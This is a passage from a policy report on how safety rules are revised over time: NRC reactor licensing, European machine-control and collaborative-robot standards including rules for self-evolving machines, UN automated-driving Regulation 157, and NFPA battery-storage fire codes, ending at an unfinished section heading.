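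The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would leave the 1974 limits in place and add a voluntary alternative. Companies that chose it would have to account for the newer findings on embrittlement, which could mean a temperature limit below 2,200°F for some fuel. For these companies, the 2,200°F figure would appear only in guidance, which is less binding than a rule but which the NRC could update without a full rulemaking.

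In return, these companies could use less cautious assumptions for the largest pipe breaks. They would still have to show that the plant could cope with such a break, but could assume that outside electricity remained available and that no other safety equipment failed at the same time. In pressurised-water reactors, these assumptions would apply to breaks larger than the biggest pipe attached to the main cooling loop. The main pipes are about 30 inches across, while the biggest attached pipe typically has an inside diameter of 10 or 11 inches.

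The NRC set this threshold using experts' estimates of how often pipes break, because it had too little data on actual breaks. It started with the break size that the experts expected once in 100,000 years of operation at a single reactor, or about once in 1,000 years across 100 reactors, and then raised it to allow for uncertainty. The NRC argues that plants could adjust their equipment to deal better with smaller, more likely breaks. It acknowledges that some changes, such as higher power, could increase overall risk, and it would require any increase to be small. The proposed rule would tighten the requirements for cladding while loosening those for analyzing large breaks.

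Comments were due by 31 August, and the agency expects to publish the final rule in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). Plants that do not choose the alternative would keep the 1974 limits and the yearly assessments. The NRC says it would consider later whether these plants need new requirements, and that it may need to do little or nothing more if most of the industry adopts the alternative.

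## Machine control and robot safety standards in Europe

The NRC's 2026 proposal would move a technical limit from a rule into guidance. European machinery law already works roughly this way. The law sets general duties, such as preventing a machine from starting unexpectedly, and harmonised standards provide the detail. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, a consultancy's status page, counts more than 800 such standards for machinery.

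### How an old standard keeps its legal force

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity until the European Commission withdraws the standard's reference from the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *Summary list of harmonised standards* (2021) has a single column for the date of withdrawal and the end of the presumption, because they are the same event. Manufacturers can therefore keep using an old standard after a committee publishes a better one, until the Commission withdraws the old reference.

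A member state can file a formal objection to a harmonised standard it considers inadequate. At a meeting in April 2026, France objected to a 2013 standard for ride-on lawnmowers and presented data on rollover accidents. Other states supported stricter requirements, but some participants said the solutions were still under debate, and the Commission put the subject on the next meeting's agenda (European Commission, draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a standard's reference so that manufacturers lose the presumption of conformity for only part of the standard, as it has done for garden shredders.

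France raised a different problem with the draft of the next edition of EN ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing machine risks. The draft would let manufacturers use alternatives to fixed and interlocked guards where those guards are impractical, but France pointed out that the new EU law requires physical barriers. The meeting agreed that the draft needed work. If nobody had noticed the conflict, a scheduled revision might have made the standard weaker than the law it supports.

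### What EN 954-1 left out

EN 954-1 (1996) covered the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe, such as the switches and relays that stop the machine when someone opens a guard. It sorted these parts into five categories, mainly by circuit structure and behavior when a part failed. Category 1 relied on well-tried components in a single channel. Category 3 required that no single fault disable the safety function, which usually meant building two channels.

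Its successor, EN ISO 13849-1, became a European standard in 2006. According to Automation World's *Europe Extends the Transition to EN ISO 13849-1*, it dealt with its predecessor's deficiencies and accommodated newer technology. It kept EN 954-1's categories and required designers to estimate how often a safety system would fail dangerously.

An example with invented figures shows why the estimate matters. Two machines have identical guards. When someone opens a guard, a switch releases a *contactor*, an electrically operated switch that cuts power to the motor. If the contactor's contacts weld together, the motor keeps running with that guard open. Suppose 10 per cent of contactors fail this way within 1 million operations. At a steady rate, that is about one dangerous failure per 10 million operations.

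Operators open the first machine's guard 8 times a day, 250 days a year, or 2,000 times a year. At that rate, such machines average one dangerous contactor failure per 5,000 years of use. Operators open the second machine's guard 100 times an hour, 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, or 400,000 times a year, which shortens the average to 25 years. EN 954-1 put both machines in the same category because their circuits are the same, even though the second is 200 times as likely to fail dangerously in any given year.

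EN ISO 13849-1 sorts the results into five *performance levels*.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | Less than 0.1 |

The second machine has one dangerous failure in 219,000 hours, or about 4.6 per million, which is level b. If the risk assessment requires level d, the designer has to add a second contactor and a circuit that detects when either has failed. The first machine has only 0.02 failures per million hours, but it is limited to level c rather than level e. Under the 2006 edition, a channel can be counted as having at most 100 years between dangerous failures, so the level still depends on circuit structure as well as failure rate.

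Programmable electronics exposed another weakness in the old method. Suppose a safety controller has two processors, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed by the time someone opens the guard. If they fail independently, both will have failed in one case in a million. But if a tenth of the failures hit both processors at once, perhaps because they run the same faulty program or sit in the same overheated cabinet, both will have failed in about one case in 10,000. That is 100 times as often, even though the controller has two channels in both cases.

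EN ISO 13849-1 requires designers to guard against such common causes and to estimate what share of faults the system's self-tests will catch. For software, the standard prescribes a process of specification, review and testing instead of a failure rate, because programming errors are present from the start and do not appear at a steady rate as wear does.

### The extension to 2011

EN ISO 13849-1 became a harmonised standard in May 2007, and EN 954-1 was to lose its presumption of conformity at the end of 2009, when a new Machinery Directive took effect. During 2009 the Commission announced that it would accept the old standard for about three more years. Drives & Controls' *EC delays Machinery Directive changes by at least three years* reported that builders of machines and control systems had complained that the new standard was difficult to apply, particularly because it required data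 on how long components run between failures. A designer can't do the calculation in the example above without that figure for a contactor.

The Commission then reversed its decision and promised a final announcement in early December, according to Process Engineering's *EC reverses decision on machinery standard extension*. On 8 December 2009 the Commission's Machinery Working Group agreed by a majority on a two-year extension, a CEN official told the trade website MachineBuilding.net (*EN 954-1 extension confirmed as two years*, 2009). *EN 954-1 gets a two-year extension … but confusion continues* reports that most member states favoured an extension. The Commission at first left EN 954-1 off its list of standards harmonised under the new directive, then corrected this on 29 December with a notice in the Official Journal, quoted in *EN 954-1 harmonised to Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC*.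 The new end date was 31 December 2011.

The case for delay was mainly practical. HSM's *Long live EN 954-1?* called compliance with the new standard by the end of 2009 a "near impossibility" for machine builders. Even Severn, in *EN 954-1 and ten reasons not to use it*, conceded that the old standard was easier, simpler and cheaper. Peter Still of Schneider Electric, which makes control equipment, told Process Engineering that EN 954-1 was acceptable for many applications but that its successors offered more safety. He denied that manufacturers would profit by selling new products to meet them. His company had a commercial interest, but the guard example supports his claim about safety.

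The extension was also more limited than it looked. Since 2007, committees had written or revised several standards for specific types of machine, and some of these no longer referred to EN 954-1. Pilz, another supplier of safety equipment, therefore warned that a builder who followed EN 954-1 might still not comply with the directive, according to Control Global's *One More EU Compromise on Machinery Safety*.

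EN 954-1 was revised after ten years, but manufacturers could rely on the old method for more than 15. Postponing its end date counts as a weakening, because it left a less demanding method in legal use for two more years. The industry's complaint was reasonable, though, since the new standard depended on data that suppliers had not yet made widely available. Unlike the American roof-test option that expired in 1977, EN 954-1 had many users, so its end date put pressure on machine builders, who lobbied against it.

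### Contact limits for collaborative robots

Conventional industrial robots work behind fences, and the guard interlocks described above keep people away. A *collaborative robot* shares its workspace with people and may touch them, so its designers need to know how hard a touch is acceptable. ISO issued the main robot standard, ISO 10218, in two parts in 2011, but did not publish numerical contact limits until February 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066.

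The limits began as a recommendation from the research institute of DGUV, the German accident insurance body. For ISO's version, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people to find the force and pressure at which each of 29 areas of the body begins to hurt. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from the robotics trade association A3, states that any incidental contact must not cause pain or injury. It adds that people assessing the risks of collaborative robots had never had such data and formulas before.

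There are limits on both pressure and force because the shape of the contact matters. IBF Solutions explains in its summary of the 2025 standard that the pressure limit is more important for a sharp edge, such as the corner of a workpiece, while the force limit usually applies when a broad or padded surface hits someone.

To use a force limit, a designer has to convert it into a maximum speed. In a simple model, the body acts as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact, and the peak force is

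F = v × √(m × k)

where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, m is a mass that combines the moving parts of the robot and the body, and k is the stiffness of the body part. With invented values of 8 kilograms for m and 25,000 newtons per metre for k, a limit of 280 newtons allows a speed of about 0.63 metres per second. Halving the limit to 140 newtons would halve the speed too. A robot that moves at half the speed may do far less work in a shift, so manufacturers have a strong interest in the limits.

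Pain is a cautious basis for a limit because pressure usually hurts before it injures. But a sample of 100 people is small for limits meant to protect nearly everyone. If one worker in 100 is unusually sensitive, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including no such person.

In 2025 ISO moved the requirements for collaborative robots into a new edition of ISO 10218. DGUV says the purpose of the move was to put verified limits in Part 2. The new edition was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine. It also added cybersecurity requirements. According to a robot maker's account in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

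The technical specification thus became part of a full standard after nine years, longer than the three to six years typical of ISO's transport committee. This does not by itself end the revision lag for the contact limits, which ISO is already working on again. In June 2025 it began a project on biomechanical thresholds, and *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the 2016 specification as the previous edition.

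### The Machinery Regulation and machines that learn

The EU's next machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It has no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. The Regulation keeps most of the old directive's requirements and adds new ones for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. The control system of such a machine must meet three conditions.

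- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year in case an authority asks for proof of compliance.
- It must allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Another requirement, which applies to every control system, is that neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot may therefore learn a faster route, as long as it still keeps a safe distance from people.

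The Regulation defines 38 terms but not "self-evolving". According to the preamble, the rules on outside checks cover safety systems that use machine learning but not software "incapable of learning or evolving". It is unclear how this applies to a common design, in which a manufacturer trains a neural network to recognise people near a machine and then freezes it before sale. The network was produced by machine learning, but it will not change again. If it does not count as "self-evolving", the manufacturer may avoid the outside check, even though the network's decisions are just as hard to explain as those of one that keeps learning.

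For safety functions that fall within the term, the manufacturer must have the design assessed by a *notified body*, a government-approved independent organisation. The EU's stated reasons were that the systems are opaque and depend on data. The Regulation also sets a general test for making such checks compulsory. A type of machine with a serious inherent risk qualifies if, for example, no harmonised standard covers it or experts are unsure how to assess its risks. A lack of knowledge therefore leads to closer scrutiny, whereas for American workplace chemicals it left the old limits in place.

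The Regulation also requires member states to send the Commission accident data, which could prompt changes to this list. The first data were due by July 2025, and more are due every five years. The first round has been difficult to use. The Commission's contractor reported that the national figures were inconsistent and had limited detail, and participants at the April 2026 meeting wanted to know in how many accidents the machine itself was at fault.

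### Whether the supporting standards are ready

The new requirements limit what a learning machine may do but don't specify how to test it. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for that detail in January 2025, a year and a half after the Regulation became law. It wanted the priority standards, including those for self-evolving machinery, autonomous mobile machines and protection against software tampering, by 20 January 2026. Follow-up standards are due by 20 January 2034, according to the annexes to the European Commission's request. IBF Solutions reported in October 2026 that the standards bodies had missed the first deadline for some of this work.

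For most other machines, the Commission plans to carry the old standards over. Technical committees have compared about 670 of them with the new or changed requirements, and the Commission expects to publish a first list before the end of 2026. Where an old standard does not cover a new requirement, the Commission can restrict the reference. In the Commission's example, a 2023 standard on two-roll mills for rubber and plastics, the restrictions would concern tampering, control systems and moving parts.

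This resembles OSHA's adoption of existing standards in 1971, since the committees are not reassessing the parts of each standard that cover unchanged requirements. But the restrictions make it safer, because a manufacturer who follows an old standard gets no presumption of conformity on points the standard does not address, and may have to go to a notified body instead.

If standards are late, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which carry the same presumption of conformity. According to the preamble, this is an exceptional fallback, and the wait for a standard's reference should last no more than a year after the drafting deadline. For the priority standards, that year ends on 20 January 2027, the day the Regulation begins to apply, so the fallback is likely to come too late for manufacturers who need to design their machines before then.

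As in 2009, industry has asked for more time. In January 2026 a group of trade associations used CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) to request that the provisions be postponed. According to IBF Solutions, industry also asked for more time on the rules for self-evolving control systems, arguing that many standards would arrive only in 2026. The Commission told the April meeting that it foresaw no delay. At the time, the standards bodies aimed to publish EN 50742, the main standard on tampering, in October 2026, which would leave manufacturers about three months to apply it. A manufacturers' representative suggested that the Commission prepare a "Plan B".

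Lawmakers did postpone the requirements for AI safety components in machines, which were going to fall under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from most of that law to avoid overlapping rules. It required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission cites machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, although those are also late.

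Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly does work once done by mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and its failure could kill someone. Between January 2027 and August 2028, a learning safety system will need an outside assessment and must meet the three conditions on self-evolving behaviour, but may not have to meet the fuller requirements of the AI Act. Machinery would have faced the same wait without the move, because the July law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. But the requirements for those products will apply automatically on that date, while the ones for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its work on time, because the July law has no automatic fallback like the one Congress used in 1991 for infection from contaminated blood.

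## Automated driving rules that began narrow

Regulators first allowed automated driving in very few places and then widened the permission. The main example is UN Regulation 157. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted it on 24 June 2020. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, lists 42 votes in favour, none against and one abstention. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, according to UN treaty records. Under a 1958 agreement, when an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle, the other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval.

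### What the first version required

An *automated lane keeping system* steers, accelerates and brakes without input from the driver, who can do something else but must take over when the system signals. *UN Regulation No 157* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) originally limited these systems to passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, drivers could use them mostly in motorway traffic jams. The drafters left out vans, buses and lorries to meet their deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

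Within those limits the rules were detailed. At 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front, and its sensors must have a range of at least 46 metres ahead. The system must monitor whether the driver is available by checking for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it must warn the driver and, within another 15 seconds, demand that the driver take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must come to a stop.

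For cars that cut in, the drafters expressed "avoidable" as a formula. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car enters the lane, the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before braking. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40, v is 5.6 and the threshold is 0.81 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 metres. The rule does not cover cars that cut in closer than that, or whose sideways movement was visible for less than 0.72 seconds.

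For other situations, the system should avoid any collision that a simulated competent and careful human driver could have avoided. One model of this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. In those 1.15 seconds, a car covers 19 metres at 60 km/h and 42 metres at 130 km/h. The UN drafters later added a second model, described in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the way testers define a scenario affects the results, and that the size of the effect depends on the driver model and the test criteria. Two assessors could therefore both follow the guidance and still disagree about which crashes were preventable.

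### From 60 to 130 km/h

In September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. Ten countries and the European Commission broadly supported the proposals, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Switzerland objected to the higher speed because it was already revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either, and referred to the forum's agreed framework for work on automation.

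The forum adopted both changes in June 2022, so the speed limit lasted two years before it was revised. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect on 4 January 2023.

| Requirement | 2020 text | 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h, if the car can change lanes by itself when the driver fails to take over |
| Vehicles | Passenger cars | Also vans, buses and lorries |
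| Sensor range ahead | 46 metres | 46 metres for systems limited to 60 km/h, rising to 150 metres at 130 km/h |
| Distance to the vehicle in front | UN figures | The same figures for cars up to 60 km/h, national traffic rules above that |
| Pedestrian crossing in clear view | Avoid a collision at any speed the system can drive | Avoid a collision up to 60 km/h, reduce the chance of one above that |
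| Crossing lane markings | Not allowed, even to avoid a crash | Allowed under set conditions |

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the amendment left the main requirements for cars about as strict as before. At higher speeds it added some demanding requirements, particularly the ability to change lanes in an emergency, because a car that stops in a fast lane is a serious hazard. But protection is lower in some respects, since the system no longer has to avoid pedestrians at every speed it can drive. People do get out of broken-down cars on these roads, even though the roads are closed to pedestrians.

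The sensor requirement also leaves less time to react at higher speeds. It is based on braking at 5 metres per second squared, which stops a car from 60 km/h in about 28 metres. The required range of 46 metres leaves another 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds, before the brakes must act. From 130 km/h the car needs about 130 metres to stop, so the required range of 150 metres leaves only 0.54 seconds. Computers can react faster than this, and most cars can brake harder on a dry road. The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it drives, and slow down when its sensor range falls.

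The new rules on lane changes protect drivers approaching from behind. The automated car must not force an approaching car to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and the gap between them must never fall below the distance the automated car travels in one second. If the sensors detect no car, the system must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. An automated car travelling at 130 km/h therefore needs sensors that reach about 51 metres back. One stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs a range of 113 metres, because the assumed car would be closing much faster.

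The 160 km/h assumption is too low for German motorways without a speed limit. If a car approaches at 220 km/h, an automated car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 150 metres, almost three times the distance required under that assumption. FEMA, a federation of European motorcyclists' associations, said in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcycle safety must come first when automated cars change lanes at high speed. In 2025 the forum narrowed the permission with a supplement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), it limits routine lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, and lane changes by heavy buses and lorries to roads with a speed limit for all vehicles.

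Until September 2027, other countries must accept approvals that an authority issued under the original 2020 text before September 2023. This matters less than the extension of the old European machine-control standard did, because a car approved under the 2020 text may still drive itself only up to 60 km/h.

### What evidence supported the wider permission

The 2022 amendment had little experience of automated driving to build on, although Rocking Robots, a trade website, reported that it drew on "the experience in various countries" since 2020. By the usual account, Honda leased about 100 equipped cars in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in May 2022, a month before the vote. Neither car could have provided experience of automated driving at 130 km/h under the regulation.

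The session reports mention no crash rates or mileage from approved cars. Delegates mainly discussed engineering questions, such as following distances, sensor range and how to avoid waves of braking in traffic. In February 2021 the French delegate warned that the group had not yet discussed some important details, including tyre performance, which can change when an owner fits winter tyres. Japan and France both called the timetable ambitious, though France thought the pace necessary. In May 2022 the group was still deciding when systems driving above 60 km/h had to be able to change lanes, and it amended the text on the last day of the meeting.

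The evidence for adding heavy vehicles was similar. The car industry proposed the extension after reviewing the existing requirements itself. The final text sets longer following distances for these vehicles, 40 metres at 60 km/h. It initially limited routine lane changes to cars and vans, and the drafters required the working party to review that limit before 1 September 2024.

Regulation 157 requires every car to have a recorder that logs events such as takeover demands, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Investigators can retrieve the log after a crash, subject to national law, but new entries may overwrite old ones once the memory is full. The regulation did not make the higher speed limit conditional on any analysis of the logs.

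### Driver assistance and the 2026 global rules

The forum regulates driver assistance separately, in Regulation 171, which covers systems that help steer, accelerate and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) lists the regulation as in force.

The forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, six years after Regulation 157. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the drafting took two years, after a decade of preparation. Countries held two votes on identical texts, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. In the first, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, and they unanimously approved the rules, which are now Regulation 185. In the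 second, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement that does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

The new rules apply from the start to more than one kind of road and more than one speed. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies automated vehicles, described them in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) as not tied to any particular technology or use. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after sale, but there is no single pass mark. The manufacturer must also write a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by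 evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

A rule that requires a safety case can cover a new technology without an amendment, so its text may stay current for longer. But its strictness is harder to judge. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". Regulation 157 uses the same idea, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that assessors could measure this risk by accident statistics, traffic violations or any other comparison with a careful driver. Authorities could therefore become stricter or more lenient without anyone changing the text, and the revision lag would not reflect the change.

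Much of the detail was still missing when the forum voted. Officials expected to submit guidance on interpreting the rules to the responsible working party in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). They had also proposed 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations to make them fit automated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Richard Damm, who chairs the working party, denied that winning over all the big car markets had weakened the text. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

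### Private standards that widened too

Private committees followed a similar path with ISO 21448. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. ISO first issued ISO 21448 in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, ISO/PAS 21448, and replaced it with a full standard in June 2022.

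The 2019 version was mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance, with a warning that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. The 2022 standard covers every level, up to cars that need no driver. It also has a section on monitoring vehicles after sale, so that developers can deal with hazards they missed. Neither version sets a maximum crash rate. Developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them, so the 2022 standard requires more work but does not clearly require a safer car.

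ISO published another provisional document, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Such documents can last at most six years, so ISO has until the end of 2030 to convert it.

UL 4600, an American standard on safety cases for automated vehicles, has changed faster. It appeared in April 2020, with new editions in March 2022 and March 2023. The 2023 edition added material on self-driving lorries. UL 4600 lists the topics a developer's safety case should cover, so a committee can add a topic without first agreeing on a numerical limit. That makes revision easier, but a new edition may also change less in practice than a new speed limit or strength requirement would.

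### The American approach: reports and exemptions

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 157. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covers how well an automated system must drive. If a car has ordinary controls and meets the existing standards, its maker can add such a system without asking NHTSA first, although states may restrict its use.

NHTSA relies heavily on crash data instead. Since June 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2025 it amended the order to give companies more time to report and to exclude some less serious crashes. The reports can alert NHTSA to a defect, and it can then seek a recall. But they do not include the total distance driven, so NHTSA cannot tell from them alone whether one system crashes more often than another.

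A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from the existing standards. The usual exemption lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Like the UN forum's first permission, it is narrow, but Congress limited the number of vehicles rather than the roads and speeds. In 2025 NHTSA promised faster decisions and extended a separate programme for test and demonstration vehicles, previously limited to imports, to those built in America. The US voted for the global rules in June 2026, but they do not bind American manufacturers unless NHTSA issues its own rule.

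### Whether widening comes too early

A narrow first permission creates pressure to widen it. A system that works only in motorway traffic jams is hard to sell, so manufacturers and the governments that support them have reason to ask for wider permission immediately. Car companies had no such reason to seek a stronger seat standard. The history of Regulation 157 supports the critics. Germany asked to more than double the maximum speed before any car could have been approved under the regulation, and the forum agreed when very few approved cars were on the road.

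Supporters can reply that waiting would have taught regulators little about higher speeds. Driving at 60 km/h in a jam may show whether drivers respond to takeover demands, but not whether sensors can detect a stopped car 150 metres ahead. Regulators need track tests and simulation for that, however long they wait. Very rare events also take a long time to measure. Suppose the target is one fatal crash in 10 million hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets it, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a fatal crash. If 10,000 owners each used the system for 300 hours a year, that would take ten years.

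This reply is weaker for injuries, which are more common. If the target is one injury crash in 100,000 hours, 1,000 cars could provide the necessary 300,000 crash-free hours in a year. Robotaxis also gather data much faster than private cars. The Korea Herald cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. At ten hours a day each, they would drive about 29 million hours a year, but these hours cannot simply be added together because the vehicles belong to several companies with different systems.

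The forum could also have raised the limit in smaller steps, requiring a set amount of driving and a review of the recorded events before each one. At least one manufacturer chose to move gradually. By the usual account, Mercedes-Benz raised its system's top speed in Germany only to 95 km/h, more than two years after the forum voted to allow 130 km/h.

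## Revision by calendar and by default: fire codes, infant products and crash ratings

Most of the revisions described so far happened because a petitioner, a court, Congress or an industry seeking wider permission pushed for them. American fire codes, American rules for infant products and European crash ratings depend less on such pressure, because a calendar or a legal default helps bring about their revision.

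### A new edition every three years

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body, writes consensus standards on fire and electrical safety. It publishes its best-known text, the National Electrical Code, every three years, most recently in editions dated 2020, 2023 and 2026. According to a notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal research agency, NFPA standards are generally revised every three to five years, and each revision takes about two years. A committee on a three-year cycle therefore has about a year between revisions. The battery storage committee had begun work on the second edition of its standard by spring 2020, less than a year after NFPA issued the first, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Codes and Standards Update Spring 2020* (2020).

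A committee can also use a *tentative interim amendment* to correct an edition before the next one is due. Someone proposes a change, NFPA invites public comments, and the committee votes on whether the change is technically sound and whether it is urgent. The amendment needs three-quarters of the votes on each question. NFPA (2019) calls it tentative because it has not gone through the full standard-writing procedure. It lasts only until the next edition, and it automatically becomes a proposal for that edition, which the committee must consider in the ordinary way (NFPA, 2017). By contrast, an American agency's interim final rule can stay in force indefinitely if nobody revisits it.

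NFPA uses these amendments routinely. It gives each proposal a number, and the numbers rose from 1287 in September 2017 to 1852 by October 2025. If the numbering is consecutive, NFPA received about 70 proposals a year across all its standards. Some apply to editions not yet published. In August 2019, NFPA (2019) amended the 2020 electrical code's rule on kitchen islands before printing the code, and HFM Magazine's *Codes & Standards* reports a committee vote on an amendment to the 2029 code.

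### Battery fires, tests and editions

Large lithium-ion batteries store electricity for power grids and buildings. An overheated cell can go into *thermal runaway*, a reaction that feeds itself, gives off flammable gas and can spread to neighboring cells. In 2016, after a request on behalf of the California Energy Storage Alliance, NFPA began work on NFPA 855, a standard for installing such systems. NFPA gave the project a special schedule and hoped to publish by the end of 2018, but issued the first edition, dated 2020, on 5 August 2019. Meanwhile, the market was growing quickly, and IAEI Magazine's *NFPA Releases New Energy Storage System Standard NFPA 855* (2019) cited a forecast that energy storage worldwide would grow thirteenfold between 2018 and 2024.

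NFPA 855 relies on UL 9540A, a test method from the testing company UL. A laboratory forces cells into thermal runaway and checks whether it spreads, first within a module, then across a rack and, if necessary, through a full installation. Designers can use good results to justify placing units closer together than the standard normally allows.

An explosion at a battery site in Arizona reportedly injured several firefighters in April 2019, and a fire at Moss Landing in California reportedly forced more than a thousand people from their homes in January 2025. The table lists these events alongside the main changes to the standard and its tests.

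| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | UL publishes the first edition of UL 9540A |
| April 2019 | Explosion in Arizona |
| August 2019 | NFPA issues the first edition of NFPA 855 |
| August 2022 | NFPA issues the second edition |
| Late 2024 | CSA, a Canadian standards body, publishes a test that burns a whole battery enclosure |
| January 2025 | Fire at Moss Landing |
| September 2025 | NFPA releases the third edition, which requires such a test |
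| March 2026 | UL adds such a test to UL 9540A |

NFPA kept to its calendar, issuing the second edition three years and a week after the first and the third about three years after that. The committee also added or revised requirements for gas detection, ventilation, explosion control and fire suppression in response to battery fires in several countries, according to the history printed with the second edition and reproduced in Hatfield Township's *Ordinance No. 702*. But the first edition came out less than four months after the Arizona explosion, and the investigation reports were not available until the following July. Any lessons that needed a full revision had to wait for the second edition in August 2022.

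UL's test was much slower to improve, although UL revised it often. It had reached a fourth edition by November 2019 and a fifth by 2025, and all five assumed that a fire starts when a single cell fails internally. *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), from the American Clean Power Association (ACP), an industry body, explains why this was the wrong starting point. Such failures are rare, estimated in 2012 at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 40 million cells. The Electric Power Research Institute reviewed battery fires with a known cause and found that most began outside the cells and modules. Stormwater or leaking coolant, for example, could cause electrical arcs across many cells at once. Some products with good UL 9540A results still caught fire, which ACP gives as the main reason for the new test.

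In the new test, a laboratory sets a whole enclosure alight, using a propane burner if necessary, and lets it burn with the fire suppression switched off. Other enclosures stand around it at the smallest spacing the manufacturer recommends. An engineer then uses the results to judge whether the neighbouring units would go into thermal runaway in the winds expected at the site.

The single-cell assumption therefore lasted about six years in NFPA 855 and more than eight in UL's own method. UL published five editions before it changed the assumption, so counting editions would not have shown how long it lasted.

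The third edition also required the new test before NFPA had an agreed method to cite, and offered only advisory guidance on how to run it. NFPA (2025) sought comments on an interim amendment, proposed by Jody Leber of CSA, that would fill the gap with CSA's method. Leber warned that laboratories would otherwise produce inconsistent results until the next edition. CSA had an interest in having its own method named, but the third edition did lack an agreed method. UL published its version six months after the third edition. It runs to 30 pages, compared with two for CSA's, but ACP criticises it for requiring little beyond temperature readings. Measurements of smoke and of the heat reaching nearby equipment are optional.

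The Moss Landing fire shows the weakness of any fixed revision calendar. Public comments closed in May 2024, and the committee had scheduled its final drafting meetings for August and October. The fire came in January 2025, too late for that round, so its lessons would have to go into an interim amendment or wait for the edition due around 2028.

### A quick correction and the votes against it

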